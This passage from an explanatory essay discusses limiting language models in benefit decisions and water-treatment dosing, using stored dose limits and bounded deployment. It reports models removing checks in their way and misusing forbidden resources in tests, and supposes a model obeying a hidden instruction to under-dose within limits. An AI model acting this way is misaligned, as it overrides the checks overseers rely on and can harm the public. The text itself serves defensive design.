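A fixed rule's errors are easier to correct afterwards because they recur in every similar case. Once the Australian government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify and cancel every debt that relied on it. If a language model had assessed each person's letters and payslips, its errors might have depended on how people described their circumstances. The department might then have had to reopen every file to find the false debts.

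### Limits on doses and on decisions

An independent dose limit works the same way whatever software chose the dose. Engineers can also accept only a number from the language model and pass it to a conventional controller, which removes most of the model's extra freedom to act.

The dose limit has to be stored where the model cannot change it. OpenAI's auditing agents found models that removed checks standing in their way, and a model could do the same to a dose limit in a file it can edit. Newer models do such things less often. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that when Anthropic deliberately left forbidden resources within reach in tests, Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and the most recent models in no more than 1.6 per cent. Even so, Anthropic states in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control,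 and advises customers to restrict what the model can reach. Permission to connect to a plant's database, for example, should not also allow the model to write new settings there.

Thapa and colleagues call this approach bounded deployment. It limits the model's authority and connections, requires human approval at set points and keeps a way to undo the model's actions. These limits prevent the worst outcomes but do not ensure good ones. Under the Taipei rules, the dose at 50 NTU could be between 15.6 and 27.3 milligrams per litre. A model following a hidden instruction to always choose the lowest permitted dose would add 20 per cent less coagulant than the curve prescribes without breaking any limit. The turbidity sensor after the settling tank should reveal the problem, but only hours later.

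Benefit decisions have no equivalent of a maximum dose. A rule requiring a pay record for every fortnight of a debt would still help, as long as the records come directly from employers or the tax office. But if a language model reads the figures from a scanned payslip, one misreading could create a false debt and satisfy the rule meant to prevent it.

Such a rule also doesn't help people when a chatbot wrongly tells them they don't qualify for a benefit. They may never apply, so there will be no decision to appeal and no debt to block. To find these mistakes, an agency would need caseworkers to check a random sample of conversations and contact the people who got wrong advice.
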